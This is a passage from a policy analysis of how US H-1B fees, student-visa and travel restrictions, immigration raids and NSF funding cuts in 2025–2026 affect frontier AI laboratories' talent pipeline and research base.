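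Even this example probably overstates the cost. In a *Fortune* article, *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn’t flinch at Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa fee*, Munis (2026) counted the H-1B applications that the Labor Department certified for each company, a step before the petition. Anthropic's number rose from roughly 10 in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 60 a year later. OpenAI's more than tripled, and Nvidia's rose 19 percent to about 765. At nearly 60 a quarter, Anthropic would file about 240 a year. If all of these were for new workers subject to the proposed $103,265 fee, Anthropic would owe about $25 million, less than a tenth of a percent of its compute spending.

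The data show that the fee did not stop the two laboratories from hiring foreigners, but they do not show that the companies are "paying up", as the headline of the *Fortune* article says. The counts include promotions and people who changed employers, neither of which triggered the fee. Both laboratories were also growing quickly and would have filed more applications anyway.

Applications fell steeply at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and less at Meta and Apple. Google and Meta are frontier developers, so this is not the clean split between frontier AI companies and the rest of the technology industry that Munis presents. Amazon could also afford the fee, though Munis suggests that it could break the budget of a company that hires H-1B workers by the thousands. Paying it for 5,000 hires would cost $500 million, in a year when the hyperscalers were spending nearly $700 billion on AI. A manager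 could still decide that an ordinary software engineer wasn't worth the extra $100,000 when others were available in the country. Slower hiring could also explain part of the decline, and Munis does not separate its effect from that of the fee.

On September 18, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to consider an employer's recent or planned layoffs of similar American workers when they review its H-1B applications, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Tightens H-1B Scrutiny Over US Layoffs, Renews $100,000 Visa Fee*. The order doesn't make rejection automatic, but it could hurt Google or Meta more than the fee does if they cut staff in one division while their AI laboratories recruit abroad, because they can't avoid the review by paying.

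### What earlier limits on H-1B visas did

Earlier limits on H-1B visas offer better evidence than the first months of the fee, because economists have had time to study how they affected companies. The annual cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, and the government later held several lotteries to decide which companies got the workers they requested.

Britta Glennon, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, found in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024) that multinational companies that relied heavily on H-1B workers expanded their foreign offices after the visa cap fell, mostly in Canada, India and China. For each worker they could not bring in, they hired about 0.4 people abroad, and the most international companies hired about 0.9.

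A frontier AI company with foreign offices can still employ most of the people it can't bring to the United States. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic also have offices abroad. An engineer in London can use the same computing clusters as one in California. The company loses some of the benefit of having its staff work together in person, and the United States loses the engineer's taxes and any company the engineer might later have started there.

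Startups have fewer alternatives. Stephen Dimmock, Jiekun Huang and Scott Weisbenner (2022) found that startups with a higher win rate in the visa lottery were more likely to raise further money and to go public or find a buyer. A Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond study cited by Munis found that companies that won visas between 2020 and 2023 increased their employment and revenue and were more likely to survive.

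An earlier study by Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen (2022) found much smaller benefits. They used tax records to study the lotteries for the 2006 and 2007 fiscal years, and found that an additional H-1B worker mostly replaced someone else the company would have employed, with no significant effect on patents. Those lotteries covered only petitions that arrived on the last day before the cap was full, so the companies may not have been typical. Still, the result suggests that not every lost visa means lost innovation. All these studies also measure the effect of an average H-1B worker, and the workers a frontier laboratory hires are far from average.

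### Whether the fee helps the largest laboratories

Critics argue that the fee protects the largest companies by pricing out smaller ones. Osmonbekov reports that the Department of Homeland Security expects its proposed fee to have a "significant economic impact" on 11,051 small businesses, 76 percent of those it analyzed. In federal rule-making, that phrase usually means a cost exceeds a small percentage of annual revenue, so the estimate does not mean that three-quarters of these businesses would have to stop hiring foreigners.

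Large laboratories benefited somewhat from the smaller lottery, which had about 25 visas for every 100 registrations in 2025 and 40 in 2026. A laboratory that registered foreign graduates of American universities owed no fee for them under the 2025 rules, and it could expect more of them to win. The new wage-based lottery further improved these graduates' chances because laboratories pay high wages. Together, the fee and the wage-based lottery would raise the share of visas that go to people with doctorates from 5.7 to 7.9 percent at current official wage levels, according to Penn Wharton Budget Model. That is about 1,900 more people a year if companies use the whole cap. Most would probably already be in the country, so the benefit to a laboratory would be keeping staff it might have lost.

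Startups could hire the same graduates without paying the 2025 fee, but had to compete with companies that could pay far more. The August 2026 proposal would be harder on startups because it covers those graduates too. A startup that had raised $3 million would spend 7 percent of it on fees for two foreign employees. Glennon expects companies to stop sponsoring entry-level workers and more of the visas to go to experienced people at large companies.

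The fee does much less to protect frontier laboratories from direct competitors. Training a frontier model requires billions of dollars for compute, and a company that can raise that much can pay the $100,000 fee for a researcher. The companies that struggle with the fee mostly build products on other companies' models, or make tools and chips that the laboratories buy. Without them, the laboratories would have fewer customers and suppliers. A future rival might fail early because it couldn't hire its first few engineers, but the effects would take years to appear.

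Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman both praised the fee when Trump announced it. Their praise is weak evidence that their companies expected to benefit, because both had good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the president. Huang also said in October 2025 that his family could not have afforded $100,000 to come to the United States.

Universities did not benefit from a less crowded lottery in 2025 because they were already exempt from it, and the new fee could exceed a young researcher's annual salary. Two large universities in the Institute for Progress survey said they would turn to other visas, including the J-1 for exchange visitors. A J-1 can work for a temporary researcher but is a poor fit for a permanent professor. If universities hire fewer AI researchers from abroad, companies will later have fewer graduates to recruit.

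### The case for the fee

In the 2025 proclamation, Trump argued that outsourcing companies had turned a program for rare skills into a source of cheap labor. Information technology workers made up 32 percent of the H-1B program in 2003 and an average of more than 65 percent in the five years before the fee. Trump cited a study that found a 36 percent discount on entry-level H-1B workers. He also cited unemployment rates of 6.1 percent among recent computer science graduates and 7.5 percent among computer engineering graduates. He wrote that the fee would still let companies hire "the best of the best".

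Some evidence supports this argument. People covered by the fee have less education and lower salaries on average than those who are exempt. In the 2026 extension, Trump credited the fee with a 92 percent fall in registrations by large outsourcing companies. The new lottery surely contributed, since it gives workers at the lowest wage level a quarter as many entries as those at the highest. But if the figure is right, companies that hire for rare skills now face much less competition for visas.

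Other evidence in the proclamation is weaker. Trump pointed to a software company that won approval for more than 5,000 H-1B workers while announcing over 15,000 layoffs. Approvals can include renewals for existing staff, and the company may have cut different kinds of jobs, so the two numbers are not evidence that foreigners replaced Americans. Trump also cited a 2017 study by John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales, which estimated that American computer scientists would have earned 2.6 to 5.1 percent more in 2001 without the foreign workers who arrived in the 1990s. The study also found that those workers raised IT output by about 2 percent and lowered IT prices, so keeping foreign programmers out may raise American wages, but it also reduces IT output.

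The fee is also a poor way to select the best workers. Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates that the wage-based lottery alone would raise the average pay of lottery winners from $112,282 to $123,438. If companies save nothing by hiring foreigners, adding the fee would raise the average further, to $131,081. But if companies underpay H-1B workers, as Trump contends, the average would be $119,832 with the fee, lower than without it, because the employers most willing to pay the fee include those that save the most on wages. Without the fee, a small company could also still hire an exceptional engineer from abroad.

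## Student visas, travel bans and immigration raids

Many of the foreigners whom AI laboratories sponsor for an H-1B first came to the United States to study. In 2025 and 2026 the government made student visas harder to get, barred entry to people from dozens of countries and held up work permits for some foreigners already in the country. The number of foreign students starting at American universities fell by about 30 percent in two years. In the first year the loss was mainly in master's programs, while frontier laboratories largely recruit researchers with doctorates. If the measures slow frontier AI, they will probably do so around 2030 or later.

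### The path from a student visa to a laboratory

A foreigner admitted to an American university applies for an F-1 student visa and interviews at a US consulate. After graduation, they can work in their field for a year under Optional Practical Training (OPT), and many science and technology graduates can work for two more, according to *Trump administration proposes a $70,000 fee for international students to work* (Ma and Hollingsworth, 2026). During that time, an employer can enter the graduate in the H-1B lottery several times, or apply for an O-1 visa if the graduate already qualifies. The last step is a green card, which gives permanent residence. People born in India or China can wait many years for one because the law limits how many go to natives of any one country.

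The administration interfered with every step, though judges or officials have since reversed about half of the measures.

| Date | Measure | Step | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | End of legal status for thousands of students | Study | Officials restored most records from April 25, 2025, after students sued |
| May 27, 2025 | Pause on new student visa interviews | Student visa | Ended June 18, 2025, with new social media checks |
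| May 28, 2025 | Plan to revoke Chinese students' visas | Student visa; study | Trump said in June 2025 that Chinese students were welcome |
| June 4, 2025 | Full or partial entry ban for 19 countries | Entry | Grew to 39 countries on January 1, 2026; still in force that September |
| December 2, 2025 | Hold on applications from people of the 19 countries | Work permit; green card | Grew to 39 countries in January 2026 |
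| January 2026 | Pause on immigrant visas for 75 countries | Green card from abroad | A judge struck it down in August 2026 |
| July 2026 | Four-year limit on student stays | Study | A judge struck it down on November 16, 2026 |
| October 7, 2026 | Proposed $70,000 fee for OPT | Work after graduation | Not final |

The pause on interviews lasted three weeks, but it came when students who start in August usually apply for visas. Arrivals on student visas in August 2025 were 19 percent lower than a year earlier, and arrivals from India were about 45 percent lower.

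The plan to revoke Chinese students' visas sounded more serious for AI. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would cover students with ties to the Communist Party and those in critical fields, which would presumably include AI. Trump abandoned the idea within two weeks, during trade talks with China, and in August he talked about admitting 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice as many as the US had. The threat may still have deterred some students. But Chinese graduate enrollment fell by only 5 percent in the 2025/26 academic year, while Indian graduate enrollment fell by 34 percent, according to *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (2026), from the Institute of International Education, which runs the main survey of foreign students.

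For AI research, Iran is probably the most important country under the travel ban. It had about 12,000 students in the United States before the ban, many of them in graduate engineering programs. The ban did not cancel existing visas, so it mainly stopped new students. The December extension (Amin, 2025, *From Palestine To Syria, Trump Expands US Travel Ban To 39 Countries*) added Nigeria, a larger source of students than Iran. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country* listed the ban as still in effect on September 1, 2026.

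The hold on applications could hurt a laboratory more per person than the entry ban, because it applied to people who had already trained in the country. An Iranian who finished a doctorate at Stanford could have a job offer from OpenAI but be unable to start because the immigration agency would not decide on the work permit. The 75-country pause affected laboratories much less, because it covered only immigrant visas that consulates issue abroad, and most researchers apply for a green card from inside the United States. PBS News' *Federal judge vacates Trump policy that suspended processing of immigration visas* (2026) reported that the judge who vacated the pause found that Rubio had exceeded his authority.

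The four-year limit would have affected almost every foreign doctoral student, because few finish that quickly. Students can now generally stay as long as they follow their visa rules. Under the limit, they would have had to ask the government for permission to finish. *Judge Strikes Down Trump’s New Visa Limit on Foreign Students* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the judge found the rule arbitrary and beyond the powers Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security.

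### The proposed fee on work after graduation

The proposed fee for Optional Practical Training (OPT) could do the most harm of the measures still pending in December 2026. The Department of Homeland Security's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) would charge $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. Fees for a graduate who worked for all three years would total $100,000. If the department also adopted its proposed H-1B fee of $103,265, the total would rise to about $203,000.

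A frontier laboratory would gladly pay $70,000 for a good researcher, but the department would bill the university. Few universities could afford that for each graduate who finds a job, so they would have to recover the money from employers or students. An employer might agree to pay for a machine learning PhD but not for a graduate with an ordinary master's degree. The strongest graduates could go straight to an O-1 visa and avoid both fees.

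The department defends the fee as a way to fight fraud and protect American workers, and calls OPT a "pipeline for cheap foreign labor". The concern about wages is reasonable, because OPT, unlike the H-1B, has no annual cap and no general minimum wage tied to the occupation. But a flat fee is a crude remedy, because it charges a company that underpays the same amount as one that offers $400,000 a year.

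Comments on the proposal were due in early November. OPT participation fell by 6 percent in fall 2026, before any final rule, according to *Fewer students are traveling from abroad to study at US universities* (Hollingsworth, 2026). Smaller graduating classes may explain some of that decline. The Institute of International Education surveyed more than 800 colleges, and 95 percent expected foreign students to look at other countries if the government restricted OPT.

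### How far foreign enrollment fell

The table shows changes from the year before. The 2025/26 figures come from the institute's full count. The fall 2026 figures come from its early survey, which does not separate master's from doctoral students.

| Group | 2025/26 | Fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New foreign students | −18% | −15% |
| All foreign graduate students | −13% | −15% |
| Master's students | −22% | |
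| Doctoral students | +3% | |
| Foreign undergraduates | −0.3% | −3% |
| Graduates on OPT | +14% | −6% |

Early surveys cover only some colleges, but the previous one was close to the full count. IIE's *Fall Snapshot Key Findings 2025* (2025) reported a 17 percent decline in new students, and the full count later showed 18 percent. Two such declines in a row leave the number of new students 30 percent below fall 2024.

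The National Student Clearinghouse's *Fall Undergraduate Enrollment Shows Overall Growth Despite Decline at Private Colleges* reported a smaller decline in foreign graduate enrollment in fall 2025, of 5.9 percent, or about 10,000 students. The Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects enrollment records from colleges, identified only about 148,000 foreign graduate students in its *Spring 2026 Enrollment Trends*, while the institute counted 423,078 for the academic year. The institute's figure is therefore probably the better guide to the national total, but the gap is a reason not to rely too heavily on exact percentages.

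The measures of 2025 do not explain the whole decline. New foreign enrollment had already fallen by about 7 percent in fall 2024. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the number of graduate students dropped after rising by about 50 percent over several years, so some decline was likely anyway. In the fall 2026 survey, 88 percent of colleges cited visa applications as a cause and 70 percent cited travel restrictions, but colleges also mentioned the cost of an American degree and competition from other countries. These answers reflect the impressions of admissions offices, not responses from the students who stayed away.

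The increase in doctoral students is encouraging for AI laboratories, but it could hide a smaller entering class in fall 2025. Each year's entrants make up only about a fifth of all doctoral students, so 15 percent fewer entrants would have lowered the total by only about 3 percent, and growth from earlier years could have offset that. Universities that lost federal research money also offered fewer doctoral places, so visas would not be the only cause of a smaller class.

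### Computer science students and the job market

Computer science enrollment fell faster than foreign enrollment as a whole. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reported Clearinghouse data from October 29, 2026, showing that undergraduate programs had lost 18 percent of their students in two years and graduate programs had lost 27 percent.

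Few of the undergraduates missing from computer science were foreign. Total foreign undergraduate enrollment hardly changed in 2025 and fell by only 3 percent in 2026. Undergraduate computer science enrollment at four-year colleges was already down 8.4 percent in spring 2026, according to Higher Ed Dive. The obvious explanation, which has almost nothing to do with immigration policy, is that young Americans see AI doing the work of junior programmers and choose other subjects.

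Foreign students matter more in graduate programs, where they have made up roughly 70 percent of full-time computer science students. If their number fell as fast as foreign graduate enrollment in all subjects, by 13 percent and then 15 percent (26 percent in total), they would account for 18 of the 27 percentage points. But their number may have fallen faster, because Indian students, whose numbers fell most, often choose computer science. A 35 percent fall would account for more than 24 points. Foreign students probably explain between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the graduate decline. This split is rough because it combines figures from two organizations that count different groups.

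Some of those foreign students stayed away for reasons other than visas. Many pay for an American master's degree with a loan they expect to repay from an American salary, so a poor market for junior programmers discourages them too. Matthew Holsapple, the National Student Clearinghouse's research director, told Michigan Public that both AI and the loss of foreign students contributed to the fall in computer science enrollment. The timing fits both explanations, because graduate enrollment in the subject had already fallen by 14 percent in fall 2025, according to the Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling*.

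### How much laboratories depend on immigrants

No frontier laboratory publishes its researchers' nationalities, so the available figures come from conference papers, credits and leaks. All of these figures show that immigrants do a large part of the work.

The longest series on the origins of AI researchers in the United States uses papers from NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, and treats the country of a person's first degree as a rough sign of origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 31 percent of authors at American institutions in 2019 had a first degree from the United States and 27 percent had one from China. In a later round of the same study, the Chinese share was 38 percent in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The Economist repeated the exercise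 in 2026 with a random sample of 600 papers from the December 2025 conference and found that about 35 percent of these authors had a first degree from China and about the same share had one from the United States.

Evidence from the companies themselves is weaker. The Economist also found that 15 percent of 483 people credited by OpenAI for GPT-5, its main model of August 2025, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The share of Chinese researchers is probably higher, because the credits include marketing and design staff and the method misses Chinese people who studied only abroad. A leaked list from June 2025 described half of the first staff of Meta's superintelligence laboratory as coming from China, but this was one small team that Meta had assembled by hiring stars from its competitors.

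The National Foundation for American Policy, a think tank that favors immigration, reported in 2023 that 28 of 43 leading American AI companies had at least one immigrant founder.

### Whether researchers still move to the United States

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* tracks the net flow of people who publish AI research or file AI patents, which is the number who move to a country minus the number who leave. Net flow to the United States fell 92 percent, from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The often-quoted 89 percent fall in AI researchers moving to the United States is also a fall in net flow, not in arrivals.

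A net flow can fall sharply even when arrivals change little. For example, if 1,000 researchers arrive each month and 675 leave, the net flow is 325. If arrivals then fall 15 percent to 850 and departures rise to 824, the net flow drops to 26. Without separate counts of arrivals and departures, the index cannot show whether American laboratories are attracting fewer people or losing more.

The numbers are also small. They are twelve-month averages, so 26 appears to mean 26 people a month, or about 312 a year. The index counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, and even at the 2022 peak, net migration added less than 2 percent a year to that group. The data come from the company Zeki, which does not identify talent inside China, so they contain little information about China, the country that matters most here.

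The decline also began too early for the 2025 measures to have caused most of it. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025) dates its start to late 2022 and reports three suggested causes: less hiring by large companies, cuts to federal science funding, and other countries' efforts to build their own AI. The funding cuts came only in 2025. The United States still gained more people than it lost that year, while Canada, Germany and India had net losses.

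### Chinese researchers who stay, leave or never come

Most of the leading Chinese researchers who were in the United States before the measures have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 who had papers at the 2019 conference and were working or studying at American institutions at the time. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. Companies employed 41 of the 87, and another 40 were professors.

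The ten who went back included some unusually influential people, such as Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download, and some American startups build on them. Losing one such person may matter more than the average suggests. But Yang left well before 2025, by which time Chinese companies had begun to offer work close to the frontier, and an easier visa might not have kept a founder who wanted to build a company at home.

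The Economist found that the share of authors with a Chinese first degree who had never left China rose from about a third in 2019 to 58 percent in 2022 and 68 percent in 2025. Most of the increase came before 2022, during the pandemic and after Trump's first-term limits on Chinese graduate students. The share of Chinese authors with a foreign graduate degree who had returned home also rose, from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025.

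These percentages overstate other countries' loss, because the number of Chinese researchers grew so much. In 2019, 29 percent of all authors had started in China and about two-thirds of those worked or studied abroad, or 19 percent of the total. In 2025, half had started in China and 32 percent of those were abroad, or 16 percent of the total. The conference accepted more than three times as many papers in 2025, so the number of Chinese-educated authors outside China must have grown considerably. American laboratories can hire from a larger pool of Chinese researchers than in 2019, but the pool available to their Chinese competitors has grown much faster.

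The staff of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, show how good that domestic supply has become. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution examined the 356 researchers credited on the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers it could trace, 145 had never held a post outside China. The report also found that most of those who had trained in the United States went home, and treated this as an American failure to keep talent. That inference is weak because the study covered only people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, so it would miss a Chinese student who stayed in California and joined Google. Sheehan and Zhuang measured retention the right way, by starting with people in the United States and checking who left.

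Chinese students also faced pressure from outside the visa system. The Economist reported that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked about its ties to Chinese institutions. Such decisions can keep out future researchers who would have received visas.

### Today's researchers and those of 2030

Established researchers can usually still get in, and AI laboratories seem able to find staff. The number of O-1 visas issued each year rose by more than half between 2014 and 2024, to just under 20,000, though many went to artists, performers and athletes. Petitions for O-1 workers in science and technology rose from about 3,550 in the 2021 fiscal year to 4,570 in 2022, after the government clarified how they could qualify. These counts end before the 2025 measures, so they don't show whether the growth continued.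 Munis found that OpenAI and Anthropic also filed far more H-1B applications in early 2026 than a year before.

The larger loss is of people who were not yet established. Without the decline in new students, American universities would have enrolled about 134,000 more across fall 2025 and fall 2026. Most would have pursued a master's or bachelor's degree and never worked on a frontier model. If one in a thousand had eventually joined a frontier laboratory's research staff, the loss would be about 134 people, spread over many years. The five largest developers could replace that many by hiring from universities and smaller companies.

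Losing even a few students can matter a great deal. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and six of its eight authors were born outside the United States. Nobody could have predicted their contribution when they were 22. A system that admits only proven researchers will miss such people, and the strongest students are also the most likely to have offers from Zurich, Toronto or Beijing. But a student who goes to Toronto may still join an American laboratory after graduating. The country loses that person permanently only if they settle elsewhere or if the proposed fees are still an obstacle.

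The measures therefore probably make little difference to frontier AI before about 2028. The delay could become noticeable in the 2030s if foreign enrollment stays low and doctoral numbers start to fall as master's numbers have. The fall 2026 survey is a poor sign, because total graduate enrollment fell slightly more than it had the year before.

### The raid on the Georgia battery plant

Immigration enforcement also affected the workers who build factories. On September 4, 2025, federal agents arrested about 475 people at a site near Savannah, Georgia, where Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building a $4.3 billion battery plant. More than 300 were South Koreans, many of them engineers and technicians installing equipment. Most flew home on a chartered plane a week later. Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, said the raid would delay the plant by at least two to three months.

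The plant was meant to supply electric cars, so the raid did not delay any AI hardware. It worried chipmakers because they also send experienced staff from home to install machines and train local workers when they open a fab abroad. TSMC delayed its first Arizona fab in 2023 because it could not find enough people with those skills, and brought in workers from Taiwan. Samsung in Texas and SK Hynix in Indiana were in a similar position in 2025. LG suspended most business travel to the United States after the raid, and South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, warned that companies would hesitate to invest.

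No visa fits this work well. The H-1B lottery is too slow and uncertain, and the L-1 is only for a company's own staff, while many of the installers worked for subcontractors. Companies had long sent such workers as business visitors, on a B-1 visa or under the visa waiver program. Visitors may install or repair equipment that a foreign company has sold to an American buyer, but they may not do ordinary building work, and on a half-finished site they can easily end up doing some.

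The US government soon tried to repair the damage. On September 30, American and South Korean officials confirmed that Korean workers could use B-1 visas and visa waivers to install, service and repair equipment for their companies' American projects. They also agreed to set up a special desk for investors at the US embassy in Seoul. The agreement mostly clarified existing rules. It helped companies that feared another raid but didn't let them bring in more kinds of workers. Versions of a bill to give South Koreans 15,000 work visas a year had been before Congress for more than a decade. In November Trump defended the use of foreign experts at chip factories, and said a company opening one in Arizona would have to bring thousands of people with it.

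TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix kept their American projects despite the raid. A delay of a few months at one of their fabs would have little effect on the supply of AI chips before 2028, for the same reason that a tariff on chipmaking tools would have little effect.

Enforcement could affect data centers sooner, because building them takes many electricians, pipefitters and laborers, and about a quarter of American construction workers are immigrants. In a summer 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, 28 percent of construction companies said that immigration enforcement had affected them in the previous six months, usually because their own workers or a subcontractor's had stopped coming. Immigration agents had visited only about 5 percent of the companies. Data center builders can pay more than other builders for the remaining workers, so much of the shortage probably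 fell on housing and other projects.

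## Cuts to university research funding

Doctoral students, both foreign and American, often depend on research grants for their pay, and in computer science much of that money comes from the NSF. Trump asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by more than half for 2026 and again for 2027. Congress refused for 2026, and neither chamber has proposed a cut that deep for 2027. But the NSF awarded far fewer new grants in both 2025 and 2026, partly because officials held back money that Congress had approved. This has probably had little effect on frontier AI so far, because companies now build the leading models, and university ideas and graduates take years to reach those companies. The effect could become noticeable in the 2030s.

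### Requests, budgets, awards and cancellations

A president's budget request has no legal force. Congress decides how much NSF may spend, and the agency chooses which projects to fund. Reports of "cuts" can refer to any of these steps, or to the cancellation of existing grants. The table separates them by fiscal year, which begins on October 1 of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | President's request | Congress | Money and new grants awarded | Grants cancelled |
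|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10.2 billion (Biden) | $8.8 billion | About $8.2 billion; about 8,650 grants | About 1,750, mostly in spring 2025 |
| 2026 | $3.9 billion | $8.75 billion | $6.3 billion and 6,200 grants by mid-September | |
| 2027 | $4.0 billion | Undecided: House $7.0 billion, Senate $8.8 billion | | |

The requests and past budgets come from NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). Congress rejected the 2026 request by votes of 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* (2026). In November, McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026) reported that House appropriators want a 20 percent cut for 2027 and Senate appropriators want a small increase. They have not yet agreed, so NSF is running on stopgap funding that expires on December 11, 2026.

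In 2025 NSF committed about as much money as in 2024 but made fewer new grants. In 2026 it committed less money too. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reported that NSF had committed $6.3 billion two weeks before the fiscal year ended, compared with $8.1 billion a year earlier. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research and matters much less to frontier AI, was on course to match its 2025 total.

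The grant cancellations received the most attention but took little money from AI research. Scientific American reported in spring 2025 that NSF had ended roughly 1,040 grants worth $739 million in two weeks. Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software, later counted 1,752 cancelled grants, with 839 in science education, 320 in the social sciences and 593 in all other fields. NSF cancelled less than 10 percent of its active computing grants.

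NSF also suspended about 300 grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, in July 2025, after the administration accused the university of tolerating antisemitism. The mathematician Terence Tao was among those who lost funding. A judge ordered the agency to restore the grants within two weeks, so the research survived, but scientists learned that a dispute unrelated to their research could stop it.

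### Computer science

NSF normally decides in its own spending plan, without direction from Congress, how much each of its directorates, the departments that fund particular fields, will get. The figures for the computing directorate, which also pays for much of the agency's AI research, are therefore less complete than those for the whole agency.

| | Computing directorate |
|---|---|
| Planned spending, 2025 | $933 million |
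| Planned spending, 2026 | Probably 5 to 17 percent below 2024 (estimate) |
| Requested for 2027 | $346 million, 63 percent below 2025 |
| New grants, 2026 | 474 by July 5, compared with an average of 838 by that date in 2021–24 |
| Cancelled grants | Less than 10 percent of active grants |

The 2026 estimate is based on figures from Widder (2026), *TIP Was Sold as an Addition*, a critical analysis of NSF's spending plan. NSF's six traditional research directorates lost $860 million, or 16 percent, between 2024 and 2026. Biology fell 27 percent, geosciences 22, engineering 17 and the social sciences 40. Applied to the 2025 budgets, those four cuts total about $625 million. The other two directorates, computing and the mathematical and physical sciences, must have lost the remaining $235 million, about 9 percent of their combined budget. Widder reports that each directorate fell by more than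 5 percent, so computing lost at most about 17 percent.

Computing did better than most fields in grants as well. It had received 474 grants by early July, 43 percent fewer than usual, while grants across NSF were down 63 percent, according to data in *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal 2026), from an association of research universities. The full-year decline in computing was probably smaller than 43 percent, because NSF made many awards late in the summer. By mid-September the agency's total was about 45 percent below the full-year average for 2021–24.

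The effect of the cuts depends on where else computer scientists can get money. According to the Computing Research Association's *NSF Budget Cuts Would Put the Future of U.S. Innovation and Security*, NSF funds nearly 80 percent of fundamental computing research at American institutions. That figure probably covers only federal funding, since NSF has used a similar one that way. Companies, foundations and universities also pay for computing research.

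### The money held back in 2026

When Congress passed the 2026 budget in January, it told NSF not to cut any directorate by more than 5 percent from its 2024 level. *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* (Mervis, 2026) reported in June that the agency was cutting hundreds of basic research programs by 20 to 30 percent or more. Some managers had learned their budgets only that month. NSF made no awards from June 4 to June 12, according to Grant Witness (2026), a nonprofit that tracks federal grants.

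Only the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, which Congress created in 2022 to help turn research into products, gained funding. Its budget rose from $618 million in 2024 to $901 million in 2026, while NSF's main research account, which funds it and the six traditional research directorates, stayed the same. The $283 million increase accounts for a third of what the traditional directorates lost. Most of the rest went to programs that span several fields, to administration and to polar research.

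Insiders told Mervis they suspected the cuts would pay for X-Labs, a new $1.5 billion program in the technology directorate that would give perhaps half a dozen teams up to $300 million each over six years. Their suspicion is plausible because the program would cost about $250 million a year, close to the directorate's increase, but NSF has not explained where the money will come from.

NSF also left a larger sum unspent. By August it had moved $1 billion into a central account, according to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Nature* reporting. An employee said most of it was for Grand Research Challenges, a program whose subjects include AI. By October NSF had withheld $1.4 billion, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026).

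NSF does not have to return this money yet. Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026) reports that the agency can spend its 2026 budget through September 2027, and that a spokesperson blamed some of the delay on the government shutdown of autumn 2025. If the $1.4 billion goes to AI in 2027, the field could end up with more money than it otherwise would have, but that would not help a professor who had to dismiss a research team in 2026. One university told Agarwal that its successful proposals now take 395 days to receive an award.

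### Why the number of new grants exaggerates the loss

NSF used to pay many grants in yearly installments. It now usually pays the whole amount at the start, which reduces the number of new grants for a few years even if total spending stays the same. For example, under the old system, a program with $60 million a year for three-year grants of $600,000 could start 100 grants a year, paying $200,000 toward each in that year and spending the other $40 million on grants from the previous two years. The table shows what happens when the program starts paying the full amount of new grants at the start.

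| Year | Owed on older grants | New grants | Grants under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $40 million | 100 | 300 |
| 1 | $40 million | 33 | 233 |
| 2 | $20 million | 67 | 200 |
| 3 | None | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | None | 100 | 267 |
| 5 | None | 100 | 300 |

New grants fall by two-thirds in the first year, but the amount of research under way never falls by more than one-third, and both recover. This probably explains much of what happened in 2025, when spending was level but new grants fell by more than a fifth. It can't explain the lower spending in 2026. Even a temporary gap does lasting damage to people who needed a grant during it, such as a new professor who must win one to get tenure.

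### How university ideas reach frontier models

Universities no longer build the most capable models. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023) found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* that companies built 96 percent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 percent in 2010. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index attributed nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024 to companies, though universities still produced the most highly cited papers.

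Companies also discovered the largest recent improvements in training efficiency. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular innovations, and compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM, at several sizes. Together with estimates from other papers, their experiments accounted for a gain of about 6,900 times. Most of that gain came from the switch to the transformer, which Google researchers invented, and much of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data, which DeepMind worked out in 2022.

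Much of the university research behind those discoveries took place outside the United States. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio developed the attention mechanism central to the transformer at the University of Montreal in 2014. Sepp Hochreiter in Munich and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano published the LSTM in 1997. American companies could use both freely, so a cut to NSF funding removes only part of the public research available to them.

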